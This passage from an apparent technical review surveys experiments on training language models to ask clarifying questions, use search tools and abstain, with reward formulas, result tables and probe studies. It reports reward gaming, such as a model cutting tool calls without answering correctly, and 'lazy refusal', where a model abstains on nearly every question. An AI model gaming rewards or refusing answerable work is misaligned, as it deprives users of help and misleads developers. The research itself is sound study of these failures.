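Herlihy and colleagues argued that scoring one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions, but they did not train a model to test this. Other researchers have compared models before and after preference training, and several groups have designed rewards that depend on what happens after the user replies.

### What ordinary preference training does

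In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three things people do to make sure they understand each other: asking what somebody meant (clarification), asking for more detail (follow-up), and signalling understanding with words such as "I see" (acknowledgment). They took conversations from emotional support, English teaching and persuasion, and had a language model write each of the expert's messages (the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's) from the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then sorted the human and machine messages by type. In emotional support, human supporters asked for clarification in about 3% of their turns, and GPT-3.5 never did.

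A model could ask plenty of questions in the wrong places, so the researchers also measured how well the model and the human agreed on which act to use at each point. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

To find out which stage of training matters, the researchers trained Mistral 7B and saved ten checkpoints during each stage. Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on agreement. DPO lowered agreement for all three acts, and longer training lowered it further. The researchers also tested Llama 7B models that another group had trained on human feedback. After PPO, the three acts became 7.0% less common on average and agreement fell by 39.0%. After DPO, the acts became 12.1% less common and agreement fell by 42.5%.

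These averages cover three acts, and clarification is the rarest. In the Mistral experiment, clarifications went from 0.47% of messages before DPO to 0.93% after, a change within the margin of error, while follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%. The study is therefore good evidence that preference training makes a model's timing of these acts less like a human's, but weaker evidence that it makes clarifying questions rarer.

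The preference data is consistent with this. In UltraFeedback, the AI-rated dataset the researchers used for DPO, 13.8% of preferred examples contained a question, compared with 18.4% of dispreferred ones. Human raters were less consistent, slightly favouring replies that ended with a question in two of the three datasets described earlier.

Later evidence is less direct. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found that Qwen3.5-27B asked about missing information in roughly 2% of incomplete requests. A prompt encouraging questions raised this to between 38% and 47%, so the model could ask but rarely did so by default. With the prompt, however, it also asked questions on 43% of requests that were already complete, so the prompt did not teach it when to ask. The researchers blame training that rewards direct answers, but they tested only the finished model, so their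 results cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

### Judging a question by where it leads

An early alternative was to reward questions that make a good response more likely. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had one model question another, which played a user with a hidden persona. GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote an ideal response to the user's task. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each task and persona, kept the one that made the ideal response most probable, and fine-tuned the questioner on it. After two rounds of training, its responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. The researchers warn that a model trained only on the questions may forget how to answer and never stop asking, so they also trained it on final responses. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) also trained against the worst conversations, to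 discourage irrelevant questions.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) kept the usual comparison of two replies but changed how they produced the labels. They used search questions for which human annotators had recorded one or more acceptable answers.

1. The model writes six candidate questions and one direct answer to a request.
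2. For each acceptable answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each candidate question.
3. A second model reads the request, the question and the reply, and gives a final answer.
4. A candidate question scores the share of simulated users who receive the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users whose wanted answer it matches.
5. The higher score wins the comparison, and ties go to the direct answer. DPO then trains the model on the resulting pairs.

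Suppose a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could mean the men's or the women's team. A direct answer about the men's team satisfies one of the two simulated users and scores 0.5. Asking which team the user means can score 1. A question too vague to change the final answer also scores 0.5, and the direct answer is preferred when the scores are equal.

The table gives results on AmbigQA, a test in which 60% of the requests are ambiguous. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures the overlap between the system's answers and the answers the simulated users wanted.

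| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained by imitation | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by two-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, two-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ordinary reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, was poor at judging which question to ask. It ranked questions only against each other, not against direct answers, so the experiment does not test whether such a reward model makes a language model stop asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi only speculate that it does.

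Some of the gain may come from the simulated users. Always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25 to 38 even on requests with a single acceptable answer, where there is nothing to clarify. The researchers conclude that questions can help a model recover facts, but their simulated users could see the wanted answer when they wrote each reply. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it. A real user who doesn't know the answer could not give the same help.

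The version that could choose whether to ask did so on 56% to 61% of requests, but its choices barely matched human judgments of ambiguity. For Llama 2, they agreed with the human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising clear requests that it could already answer correctly. Its questions may therefore reflect uncertainty about the answer more than uncertainty about what the user meant.

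CollabLLM, a 2025 project by Wu and colleagues, likewise scores replies by their effect on later turns of a simulated conversation. When Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested the released model on incomplete requests, it asked a clarifying question in 3% to 4% of cases, compared with about 1% for the model it was built from. They attribute the small gain to CollabLLM's focus on document editing, code and mathematics.

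### Rewarding the reply's contribution

A final answer can be right by luck after a useless question. CIGAsk, a method from September 2026, therefore measures how much the user's reply helped. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, keep an unchanging copy of the model and record how probable it finds the right answer with and without the reply. The information gain is

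IG = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it).

The reward has three parts:

- a score from 0 to 1 for the final answer's overlap with the reference answer;
- 0.3 · IG for each question, with IG limited to between −0.5 and 2;
- a timing term of +0.3 for asking when the request is labelled ambiguous, −0.3 for failing to ask then, −0.3 for asking when it is labelled clear, and 0 for answering a clear request directly.

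In one of the paper's examples, the question is about the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Suppose the years are equally likely, a wrong figure scores 0, and learning the year raises the probability the copy assigns to the right figure from 0.4 to 0.8. The information gain is log 2, or about 0.69, which adds 0.21 to the reward.

| Response | Final answer (average) | Information gain | Timing | Total |
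|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a year and answers | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Asks for "more context", learns nothing, picks a year | 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| Asks which period, then answers | 1 | +0.21 | +0.3 | 1.51 |

When a request is clear and the model can answer it, answering immediately earns a reward of 1, while asking a pointless question first earns 0.7. The training algorithm rescales the information gain separately from the other two parts of the reward, so these totals show which responses score higher but not exactly how strong the training signal is.

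Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the simulated user, then removed parts of the reward. The results here are for PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text.

| Reward | Answer score | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| No timing term | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
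| Final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The last row matters most for the single-turn explanation because it shows that giving the reward at the end of the conversation was not enough to make the model ask often. The model asked on only 9% of ambiguous requests, even though its reward included no deduction for a well-formed question. This is probably because it had asked no questions in testing before reinforcement learning, despite having some in its fine-tuning examples, so training had few questions to reinforce. Rewarding information gain has the same limitation because it applies only to questions the model asks. The timing term also penalises the model for failing to ask, but it needs a label for every training request, so the developer has to decide in advance which requests deserve a question.

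The unchanging copy also mattered. When the researchers instead measured information gain with the model being trained, that model asked clarifying questions on 23% of ambiguous requests and its answer score fell to 0.607. Each of these results comes from a single run.

### Looking several turns ahead

Zhang, Bao and colleagues avoided the shortage of questions by having a stronger model write them. Their method, DialogGRPO, starts from complete requests to a commercial assistant. The researchers removed the user's goal from each request, and sometimes some of the details too, so they know exactly what is missing. The stronger model, which can see the missing information, proposes several questions at each point in the conversation, and a simulated user replies to each one. Each question starts a new branch, and branches that have revealed the same information merge again.

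Each question in this map earns points for the new information it obtains immediately, up to a cap, plus the average result of the conversations that could follow. A conversation's result is the final answer's coverage of what the user wanted, minus a deduction for each turn. This average, called lookahead, can favour a question that reveals little immediately but makes the next question more useful. The model then learns to imitate the candidate questions, with more weight given to those that score above the others at the same point.

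After DialogGRPO training, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions on 88% to 91% of incomplete requests, up from about 2%, and on 5% of complete requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-scoring conversations had already produced rates of 82% to 86% and 6%, so most of the change in how often the model asked came from training on examples of questions. Lookahead had a clearer effect on coverage of the user's needs. Without it, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.58 when the goal was missing, and from 0.67 to 0.60 when both the goal and details were missing.

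The tendency to ask clarifying questions transferred only partly to AmbigQA, which was not in the training data. The model asked for clarification on 16% of that dataset's ambiguous questions, up from 1%.

### Putting a price on questions

No fixed label can capture how much a question inconveniences a particular user. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, wrote the price into the prompt and trained one model to respond to it. The assistant could guess, list answers for several meanings, or ask one question. Its reward was

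*R* = accuracy − α · (questions asked) − β · (words in the assistant's final answer),

with accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers varied α between 0 and 20 and β between 0.1 and 5. For each request and pair of prices, they simulated many conversations, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the possible meanings, and fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed it.

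The scores of their untrained model, Gemma 2 9B, show how the penalty for asking should affect whether a model asks. On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, it scored 52.3 when it always answered directly and 62.7 when it always asked first. Ignoring differences in length, asking added about 10 points, so on average it was worthwhile at a penalty of α = 2 but not at α = 20. On clear questions, asking first lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 68.9, so it was not worthwhile even without a penalty.

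After training, the model asked questions on 55% of AmbigQA requests when there was no penalty for asking, 43% at α = 2 and 18% at α = 20. As the penalty per word rose, the share of replies that listed several answers fell from 29% to 9%. The same trained model guessed, hedged or asked depending on the reward described in the prompt. Prompting alone was unreliable. When the stated penalty for a question rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, going from 24% to 50%.

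The trained model's overall rates were more accurate than its individual choices, which shows that a model can ask the right number of questions but ask many of them in the wrong conversations. When α rose from 0 to 20 on AmbigQA, the model made 45% of the changes that the best policy would have made, and 49% of the changes it made were correct.

### Stopping after one question

A model must also decide whether one question is enough. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, November 2026) uses shopping conversations in which a customer refers to an item that could be any of several. The assistant gains 1 point for naming the right item, loses 1 for naming a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question, up to three.

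With four equally likely items, an immediate guess earns ¼ − ¾ = −0.5 on average. If each question halves the possibilities, guessing after one question earns 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 on average, and answering after two earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The second question therefore raises the average score by 0.9, even after its 0.1 penalty.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate a program that asks questions until only one possible item remains. They then tried three kinds of reinforcement learning on the resulting model. GRPO gives every step of a conversation the same credit. ArCHer trains a second network to estimate the value of each step, and also trains the model that writes the questions. BACE, the researchers' own method, leaves that model unchanged and trains only a chooser, which picks between a proposed question and a proposed answer based on which items are still possible. Below, "on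 time" means answering after exactly as many questions as the program asked.

| Training | Average reward | On time when two questions are needed | On time when three or more are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 5% | 6% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 89% | 67% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.926 | 70% | 35% |
| Imitation, then ArCHer | 0.918 | 65% | 34% |
| Imitation, then BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 83% |

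Two of the three methods made the model worse at longer conversations. One of the five GRPO runs stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations and then usually answered while several items were still possible. Only about 9% of the training conversations needed more than one question, so stopping early lost few points on average. GRPO also doesn't identify which of two questions in a conversation was useful. The paper's results on a separate development set imply that one GRPO run asked no questions there, which conflicts with the main results, so GRPO's exact rates are uncertain.

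Imitation did well here because the demonstrations were fitted to what the assistant didn't know. The program had access to the right item, but it generated the questions the assistant needed to ask. Gao, arguing against imitation, says such a fit is hard to achieve, but the researchers could achieve it because they had a list of every possible item and attribute. They also added 18,600 artificial conversations to supply enough cases that needed several questions.

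Reinforcement learning helped most when those extra examples were missing. Training only on imitation of the real conversations gave an average reward of 0.908, and adding BACE raised it to 0.945 after 2,000 training conversations. With the full set of examples, BACE raised the average reward by only 0.002, although it was better at stopping at the right time in the 48 hardest test conversations. Deciding whether to ask was easy in this test, since an unambiguous request came with only one item on the list.

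### Users who always answer

All these training methods use a simulated or scripted user who knows what they want and is willing to explain it. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's user always gives the exact attribute. The simulated user in DialogGRPO replies that it has no preference when a question misses the hidden information, but it never leaves the conversation. Zhang, Bao and colleagues therefore call their results a likely upper bound.

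We can use the shopping rewards to estimate how much this matters. Suppose one question would settle which item the customer means, but the customer leaves with probability *q* when asked, which counts as a failure worth −1. The expected reward for asking is (1 − *q*) − *q* − 0.1 = 0.9 − 2*q*. If the assistant is choosing between two equally likely items, guessing has an expected reward of 0, so it should ask unless *q* exceeds 0.45. If it is already 80% sure, guessing has an expected reward of 0.6, so asking is better only when *q* is below 0.15. A model trained with *q* = 0 will ask too often if real customers sometimes leave when asked.

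Inaccurate replies from a simulated user can make the assistant ask too few questions. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model that often misreported its assigned intention. In a check of eight cases, only one of its replies was consistent with that intention. The assistant trained with this model asked questions on 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when trained with GPT-4o, because good questions no longer led reliably to good answers. A 7-billion-parameter model, consistent in all eight cases, gave almost the same results as GPT-4o.

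### Needless questions

When most requests are clear, even a low rate of needless questions can produce many of them. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. If CIGAsk asks questions on 87% of those and 26% of the clear ones, it would ask about 140 useful questions and 218 needless ones per 1,000 requests, so more than 60% of its questions would be needless. The same training on Gemma 2 9B produced rates of 81% and 3%, which would make only about one question in six needless. The starting model therefore matters as much as the reward, although the researchers ran each combination only once.

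Whether a question is needless depends on who judges it. To check their incomplete requests, Zhang, Bao and colleagues showed two people each request alongside its complete version and asked whether the missing details warranted a question. The two people said yes at least 96% of the time. But someone who can see the missing details is more likely to think them important than a user who left them out and would have accepted a sensible default. A reward based on such judgments may teach a model to ask for everything a user could have specified. It could also lead users to disclose private information that the task doesn't require. Zhang, Bao and colleagues raise this risk, as do Shaikh and colleagues.

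### Do the questions arise without special training?

Standard RLHF can reinforce clarifying questions if raters prefer them, but the experiments give little reason to expect this to happen often. Shaikh and colleagues found no increase in questions beyond what chance could explain, and their preference data favoured replies without questions. The best evidence that questions need deliberate training comes from experiments that changed the reward or supplied examples. In these, models often went from asking about almost no unclear requests to asking about a large majority of them.

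Single-turn rewards only partly explain why models rarely ask clarifying questions. The version of CIGAsk that rewards only the final answer shows that a model that rarely asks questions during training may keep answering directly, even when asking would earn more reward. Developers therefore need to train on examples of clarifying questions and give the reward late enough to credit them. They also need to include unambiguous requests in the training set so that the model learns when not to ask.

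These experiments used models of at most 27 billion parameters and mostly short factual tasks, so they do not show how any company trained its current assistant. But they make it unlikely that ordinary preference training produces frequent, well-placed clarifying questions by accident. Needless questions are a more plausible side effect, particularly in a model trained with simulated users who tolerate any number of questions.

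## Experiments on training models to search and use tools

A reward can change how often a model calls a tool only if the model can already call it. Developers deliberately supply that ability by connecting the tool, setting a format for calls, and demonstrating or describing it to the model. The habit of calling the tool at the right time is separate, and a reward can shape it in ways the developers did not plan.

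### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model wrote commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then composed an answer from its quotations. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

Browsing gave the model current information, and citations made its answers easier to rate. Raters could compare a claim with the passage cited for it, whereas checking a long answer from scratch is slow and subjective. Contractors rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well they supported each claim, and then chose the better of two answers. They had instructions to check first for unsupported information and then whether the answer dealt with the core question. Each comparison took about ten minutes, but training used only the final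 choice. Searching therefore led to reward only when it improved the answer or its support. Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to pick sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

GPT-3 had not been trained on the browser's commands, so the researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then fitted a reward model to the raters' choices and used it in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, after which raters preferred the model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. The second, best-of-64, involved no further training. The imitation model wrote 64 answers, and the researchers used the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred that answer to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little.

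These results measure how well the model searched and wrote. They provide little evidence about when it chose to search, because the system prompted the model for an answer only after it had quoted at least one passage, which made browsing compulsory.

WebGPT's set-up may also explain why it abstained less often than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of questions under one prompt, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT's only commands for ending without an answer were for nonsensical or controversial questions, and it had no command for reporting that it couldn't find an answer. It was truthful more often than GPT-3 overall, although it sometimes quoted unreliable sites.

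### Rewarding only the final answer

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let the model choose whether to search. In the prompt, they explained how to call a search engine over Wikipedia and told the model it could search any number of times. They gave no demonstrations, and the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

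| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% | 22.9% |
| One automatic search, no training | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 30.3% |

The larger model called the search engine more often as training went on, although searching was not part of the reward. For about 100 steps, its responses became shorter as it dropped filler. It then began to search frequently, and its reward rose substantially. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained models to search without showing them examples of reasoning steps.

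CIGAsk used the same kind of reward as Search-R1, but clarifying questions did not become common. This is probably because its model asked almost no questions early in training, so the reward had little to reinforce, whereas Search-R1's prompt produced enough early searches.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, measured the change more closely in a similar training run. By step 50, the model searched at least once in almost every attempt. The share of searches made after the model already had enough evidence rose throughout training to about half.

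Reinforcement learning does not always increase tool use. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model with tools for examining images made about 0.63 tool calls per example early in training, but only 0.10 to 0.12 after 250 to 300 steps. *OpenThinkIMG* attributes the fall to the model becoming selective. This is plausible because a reward for right answers encourages tool use only where it improves the answer, and image tools may help a model less often than a search engine does.

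### Searching for what the model already knows

Tang and colleagues looked for needless searches by identifying questions that a model could answer without searching. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 searched on 83% of these questions, and two other reward-trained agents searched on practically all of them. A model fine-tuned on successful attempts searched on 53%. The tool-cost formula predicts such searches when the reward does not penalize them.

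Needless searching can also lower accuracy. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question that nobody can answer. A model without tools correctly abstains, but a model with search looks for an answer and may return a wrong one.

### Charging for each call

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, put a price on calls with a method named OTC, for "optimal tool calls". In the version for the PPO algorithm, a right answer reached with *m* calls earns

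cos(*m*π / (2*m* + *c*)),

and a wrong answer earns nothing. For search, *c* was 4. A right answer therefore earns 1 with no search, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. Under this reward, a model that is right more than 87% of the time from memory should not search, even if a search would always find the answer. A model that is right half the time should search once if that raises its accuracy to 60%, since 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.52.

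When the researchers added the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

In each table entry, the first figure is for models trained with an answer-only reward and the second is for models trained with OTC. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for which the model could run code.

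| Model and algorithm | Test | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | Natural Questions | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | HotpotQA | 3.74 → 1.46 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | Natural Questions | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 2.1 → 0.7 | 36.7% → 36.7% |

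For the 7B model trained with PPO, about two thirds of the tool calls on Natural Questions had contributed almost nothing to accuracy. With OTC, the smaller model lost almost five points of accuracy under PPO and gained four under GRPO. The GRPO version of OTC uses a different target from the PPO version, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question. OTC also delayed the collapse that GRPO training was prone to, so part of the GRPO gain may come from more stable training.

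The PPO models averaged about one call per question, which suggests that they mainly stopped repeating searches but does not show that they learned which questions need no search. Results on TriviaQA, whose questions these models more often answer from memory, are better evidence of that. The 7B model trained with GRPO averaged 0.43 calls per question there, so it must have answered at least 57% of the questions without searching. Its accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 57.8% with the answer-only reward.

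Later papers report different effects of OTC on accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC consistently lowers accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter model limited to one tool call, by 14.2% in one case. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added OTC's efficiency term to the reward for a model that checks scientific claims. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, and accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two tests.

A fixed penalty on searching is riskier. When Tang and colleagues imposed one, accuracy stayed below that of answer-only training, and the model collapsed around step 250 after cutting searches it needed. A fixed penalty also does not adjust to what the model learns during training. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

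The SAAS method keeps testing the model during training by having it attempt each question several times with search switched off and several times with it on.

- If at least two attempts succeed without search, every search is charged.
- If attempts succeed only with search, the model pays only for searches beyond the fewest that produced a right answer.
- In unclear cases, searches are free.

SAAS applies its search penalty only to fully correct answers, and only once accuracy has stopped improving. The resulting 7B model averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy, compared with 1.25 searches and 42.9% for Search-R1, and 2.19 searches and 49.8% for HiPRAG, the most accurate competing method. The SAAS model still searched on 46% of the questions it could answer without searching. In a 3B model, applying the penalty from the start cut accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%, which again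 suggests that models need to learn a skill before a reward discourages its overuse.

Other methods also adjust the reward to the question. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) varies the penalty for tool calls with the question's difficulty, and reports 18–25% fewer calls and 7–10% better performance than ordinary GRPO. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) scores a search by how much the retrieved evidence raises the estimated reliability of the model's conclusion, much as CIGAsk scores a question by its information gain.

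### When a model can search or abstain

In theory, a higher error penalty should make a model search more where searching helps and abstain where it doesn't. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) comes closest to testing this, because its agents could either search or abstain.

The experiment used a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, modified for each question. One condition removed the passage containing the answer, so the agent should abstain. Another kept that passage and added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim.

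Training Qwen2.5-7B with an answer-only reward reduced its abstention rate on questions with the evidence removed. The rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps. Other researchers had found the same loss of abstention in training without tools, and access to search did not prevent it here.

When the false copies filled the top search results, Search-R1 averaged 1.89 searches instead of 2.49 and switched to the false claim on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. An answer-only reward reinforces stopping at the first passage that states an answer, which is a good policy when the training material contains no planted falsehoods. The same reward can therefore cause needless searching on familiar questions and too little searching on contested ones.

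As a remedy, Yang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate successful searches that continue past the false copies. They then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers and a bonus for finding the right passages. They also trained a version without the penalty.

| Result | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains when the evidence is missing | 21% | 38% |
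| Finds the original passage despite eight false copies | 29% | 26% |
| Accuracy on standard questions it chooses to answer | 42% | 47% |

The penalty increased abstention but not the amount of evidence found. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the penalty multiplies the gain from a useful search by only 1.1, which would hardly change how often searching is worthwhile. The version without a penalty also comes from a single run. The extra abstentions were not well placed either, since the penalised model also abstained on 28% of questions whose evidence was available.

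Examples affected searching more than the penalty did. Without the imitation stage, the model found the original passage 9% of the time. Imitation alone raised this to 21%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 26%.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave search agents 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. Some models had first learned to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model.

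| Starting point | Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search examples | 0 | 49% | 2% |
| No search examples | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% |
| Search examples | 0 | 55% | 1% |
| Search examples | 0.2 | 49% | 24% |
| Search examples | 0.8 | 43% | 44% |

A reward of 0.05 should make abstaining worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 5%. But the model without search examples abstained on almost everything, even though it could have learned to answer half the questions. Zhang, Fan and colleagues call this "lazy refusal". Abstaining takes one step, whereas a successful search takes several that the model has yet to learn. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have made the problem worse, because it enlarges the small advantage of abstaining when every answer in a group is wrong. When Yang and colleagues used this division with their penalty of 0.1,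 abstention on answerable questions reached 61–79% within 50 training steps.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead set the reward for abstaining according to how often an earlier version of the model had answered each question correctly. In their best setting, the reward is about 0.13 for a question the earlier version answered correctly half the time and 0.45 for one it answered correctly 5% of the time. They also lower the reward when the model abstains more than expected. With search examples, the model answered 53% of questions correctly and abstained on 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 56% to 66%. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) suspends the reward for "I don't know" early in training so that the model cannot use that answer as a shortcut.

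None of these experiments measures hedging, since they score short answers without accounting for hedges. No published study appears to have raised the penalty for errors step by step while letting a model search, abstain or hedge, so it remains untested whether a model would look up answers it would otherwise hedge on.

### What the developers intended

Tool use is clearly intended, since Nakano and colleagues built a browser for their model and Jin and colleagues told theirs how to search. It is harder to tell whether the amount of searching is intended. Jin and colleagues present the growing number of searches as a sign of learning, while Wang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues treat it as a fault. Searching on 83% of questions that a model could answer unaided fits the definition of a side effect for any developer who cares about waiting time or computing costs, because the reward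 included neither.

Penalizing tool calls during training lets developers choose how much a model uses tools, but *CARE-PO* (2026) argues that methods like OTC settle on a single level and need retraining to reach another. One level may not suit everyone, since someone checking a drug dose may gladly wait for three searches, while someone who wants a synonym would rather have none. OTC's target number of calls also shifts as the model changes, because it depends on the fewest calls in the model's own correct attempts.

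## Evidence from inside the models

A model's output cannot show whether training taught the model to detect questions it can't answer or only changed how it responds after detecting them. A model that answers an impossible question may have computed no signal that the question is impossible, or it may have computed one and answered anyway. The trivia model that Che and colleagues trained until it stopped answering retained most of the answers, which suggests that training can change only the decision to answer. Researchers have to examine a model's internal computations to test whether it computes such a signal.

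### Reading a signal and changing it

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a block called an MLP transforms the result, and both add their outputs to the list. The model then converts the final list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

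Researchers can find a signal by calculating a direction from the difference between the average activations for answerable and unanswerable questions, much as Fein and colleagues calculated one for reward models. They can also fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to the activations. They often report its success as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

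A probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's reply. Researchers therefore also add the probe's direction to the activations, or remove it, and check whether the reply changes more than when they do the same with a random direction.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested prompts that have no valid answer, such as a request for cot(−540°), which is undefined. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated impossible maths and code prompts from answerable ones before the model wrote anything. Strengthening or weakening the signal along this direction changed how often the models acknowledged the problem, while the same changes along random directions did not. The models often answered impossible prompts despite having this usable signal, which Du and Hu call a failure of routing.

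### Training that changes the reply but not the signal

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, measured such a signal before and after training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on one problem about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem gave the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with an added instruction to abstain on unanswerable questions. Over only ten updates, the training made the model's next-token probabilities more like the teacher's, without using any reward or correct answer.

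| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe for unanswerable questions | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| Answers anyway after identifying the gap in its reasoning | 42.7% | 4.5% |
| Abstains on unanswerable questions | 47.0% | 86.1% |
| Answers answerable questions correctly | 90.6% | 87.1% |

The researchers fitted the probe to the model before this training and applied it unchanged afterwards. Its accuracy barely changed, although the model's replies changed a great deal. When the researchers restored the missing rate to the payphone problem and repeated the training, the model abstained on only 45.8% of unanswerable questions, so the gain depended on that information being missing.

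This is good evidence that training can make a model's replies depend on an existing signal without improving the signal. The finding applies only where the signal exists. The teacher's instruction alone had already raised abstention to 74.8%, and Li and Gu expect the method to fail on factual errors that neither the model's activations nor the instructed copy detects. They attribute the original habit of answering to training that rewards final answers. Shi and colleagues measured a loss of abstention after RLVR, which fits this explanation, but Li and Gu started from a finished model and did not test the explanation.

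### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They studied ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions included unsolved problems, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

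They measured each model's leaning before it wrote its first token. They collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The margin is

Δ = (logit of the best answering token) − (logit of the best abstaining token).

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. In one of the paper's examples, Δ is 3.25 for an unanswerable question, so the best answering token is about 26 times (*e*^3.25) as probable as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases. The measure has no category for hedges. "Paris, I think" begins like an answer, while "I think it's Paris" begins with "I", one of the 17 abstaining tokens.

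The margin was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

Each component adds its output to the running total, so that output raises or lowers the margin. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and MLP block a gate. A gate set to 1 leaves the component's output unchanged, and a gate set to 0 removes it.

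1. With the model's own parameters frozen, they adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They continued from that result with added pressure to open every gate.
3. They went back to the same result and continued with added pressure to close every gate.

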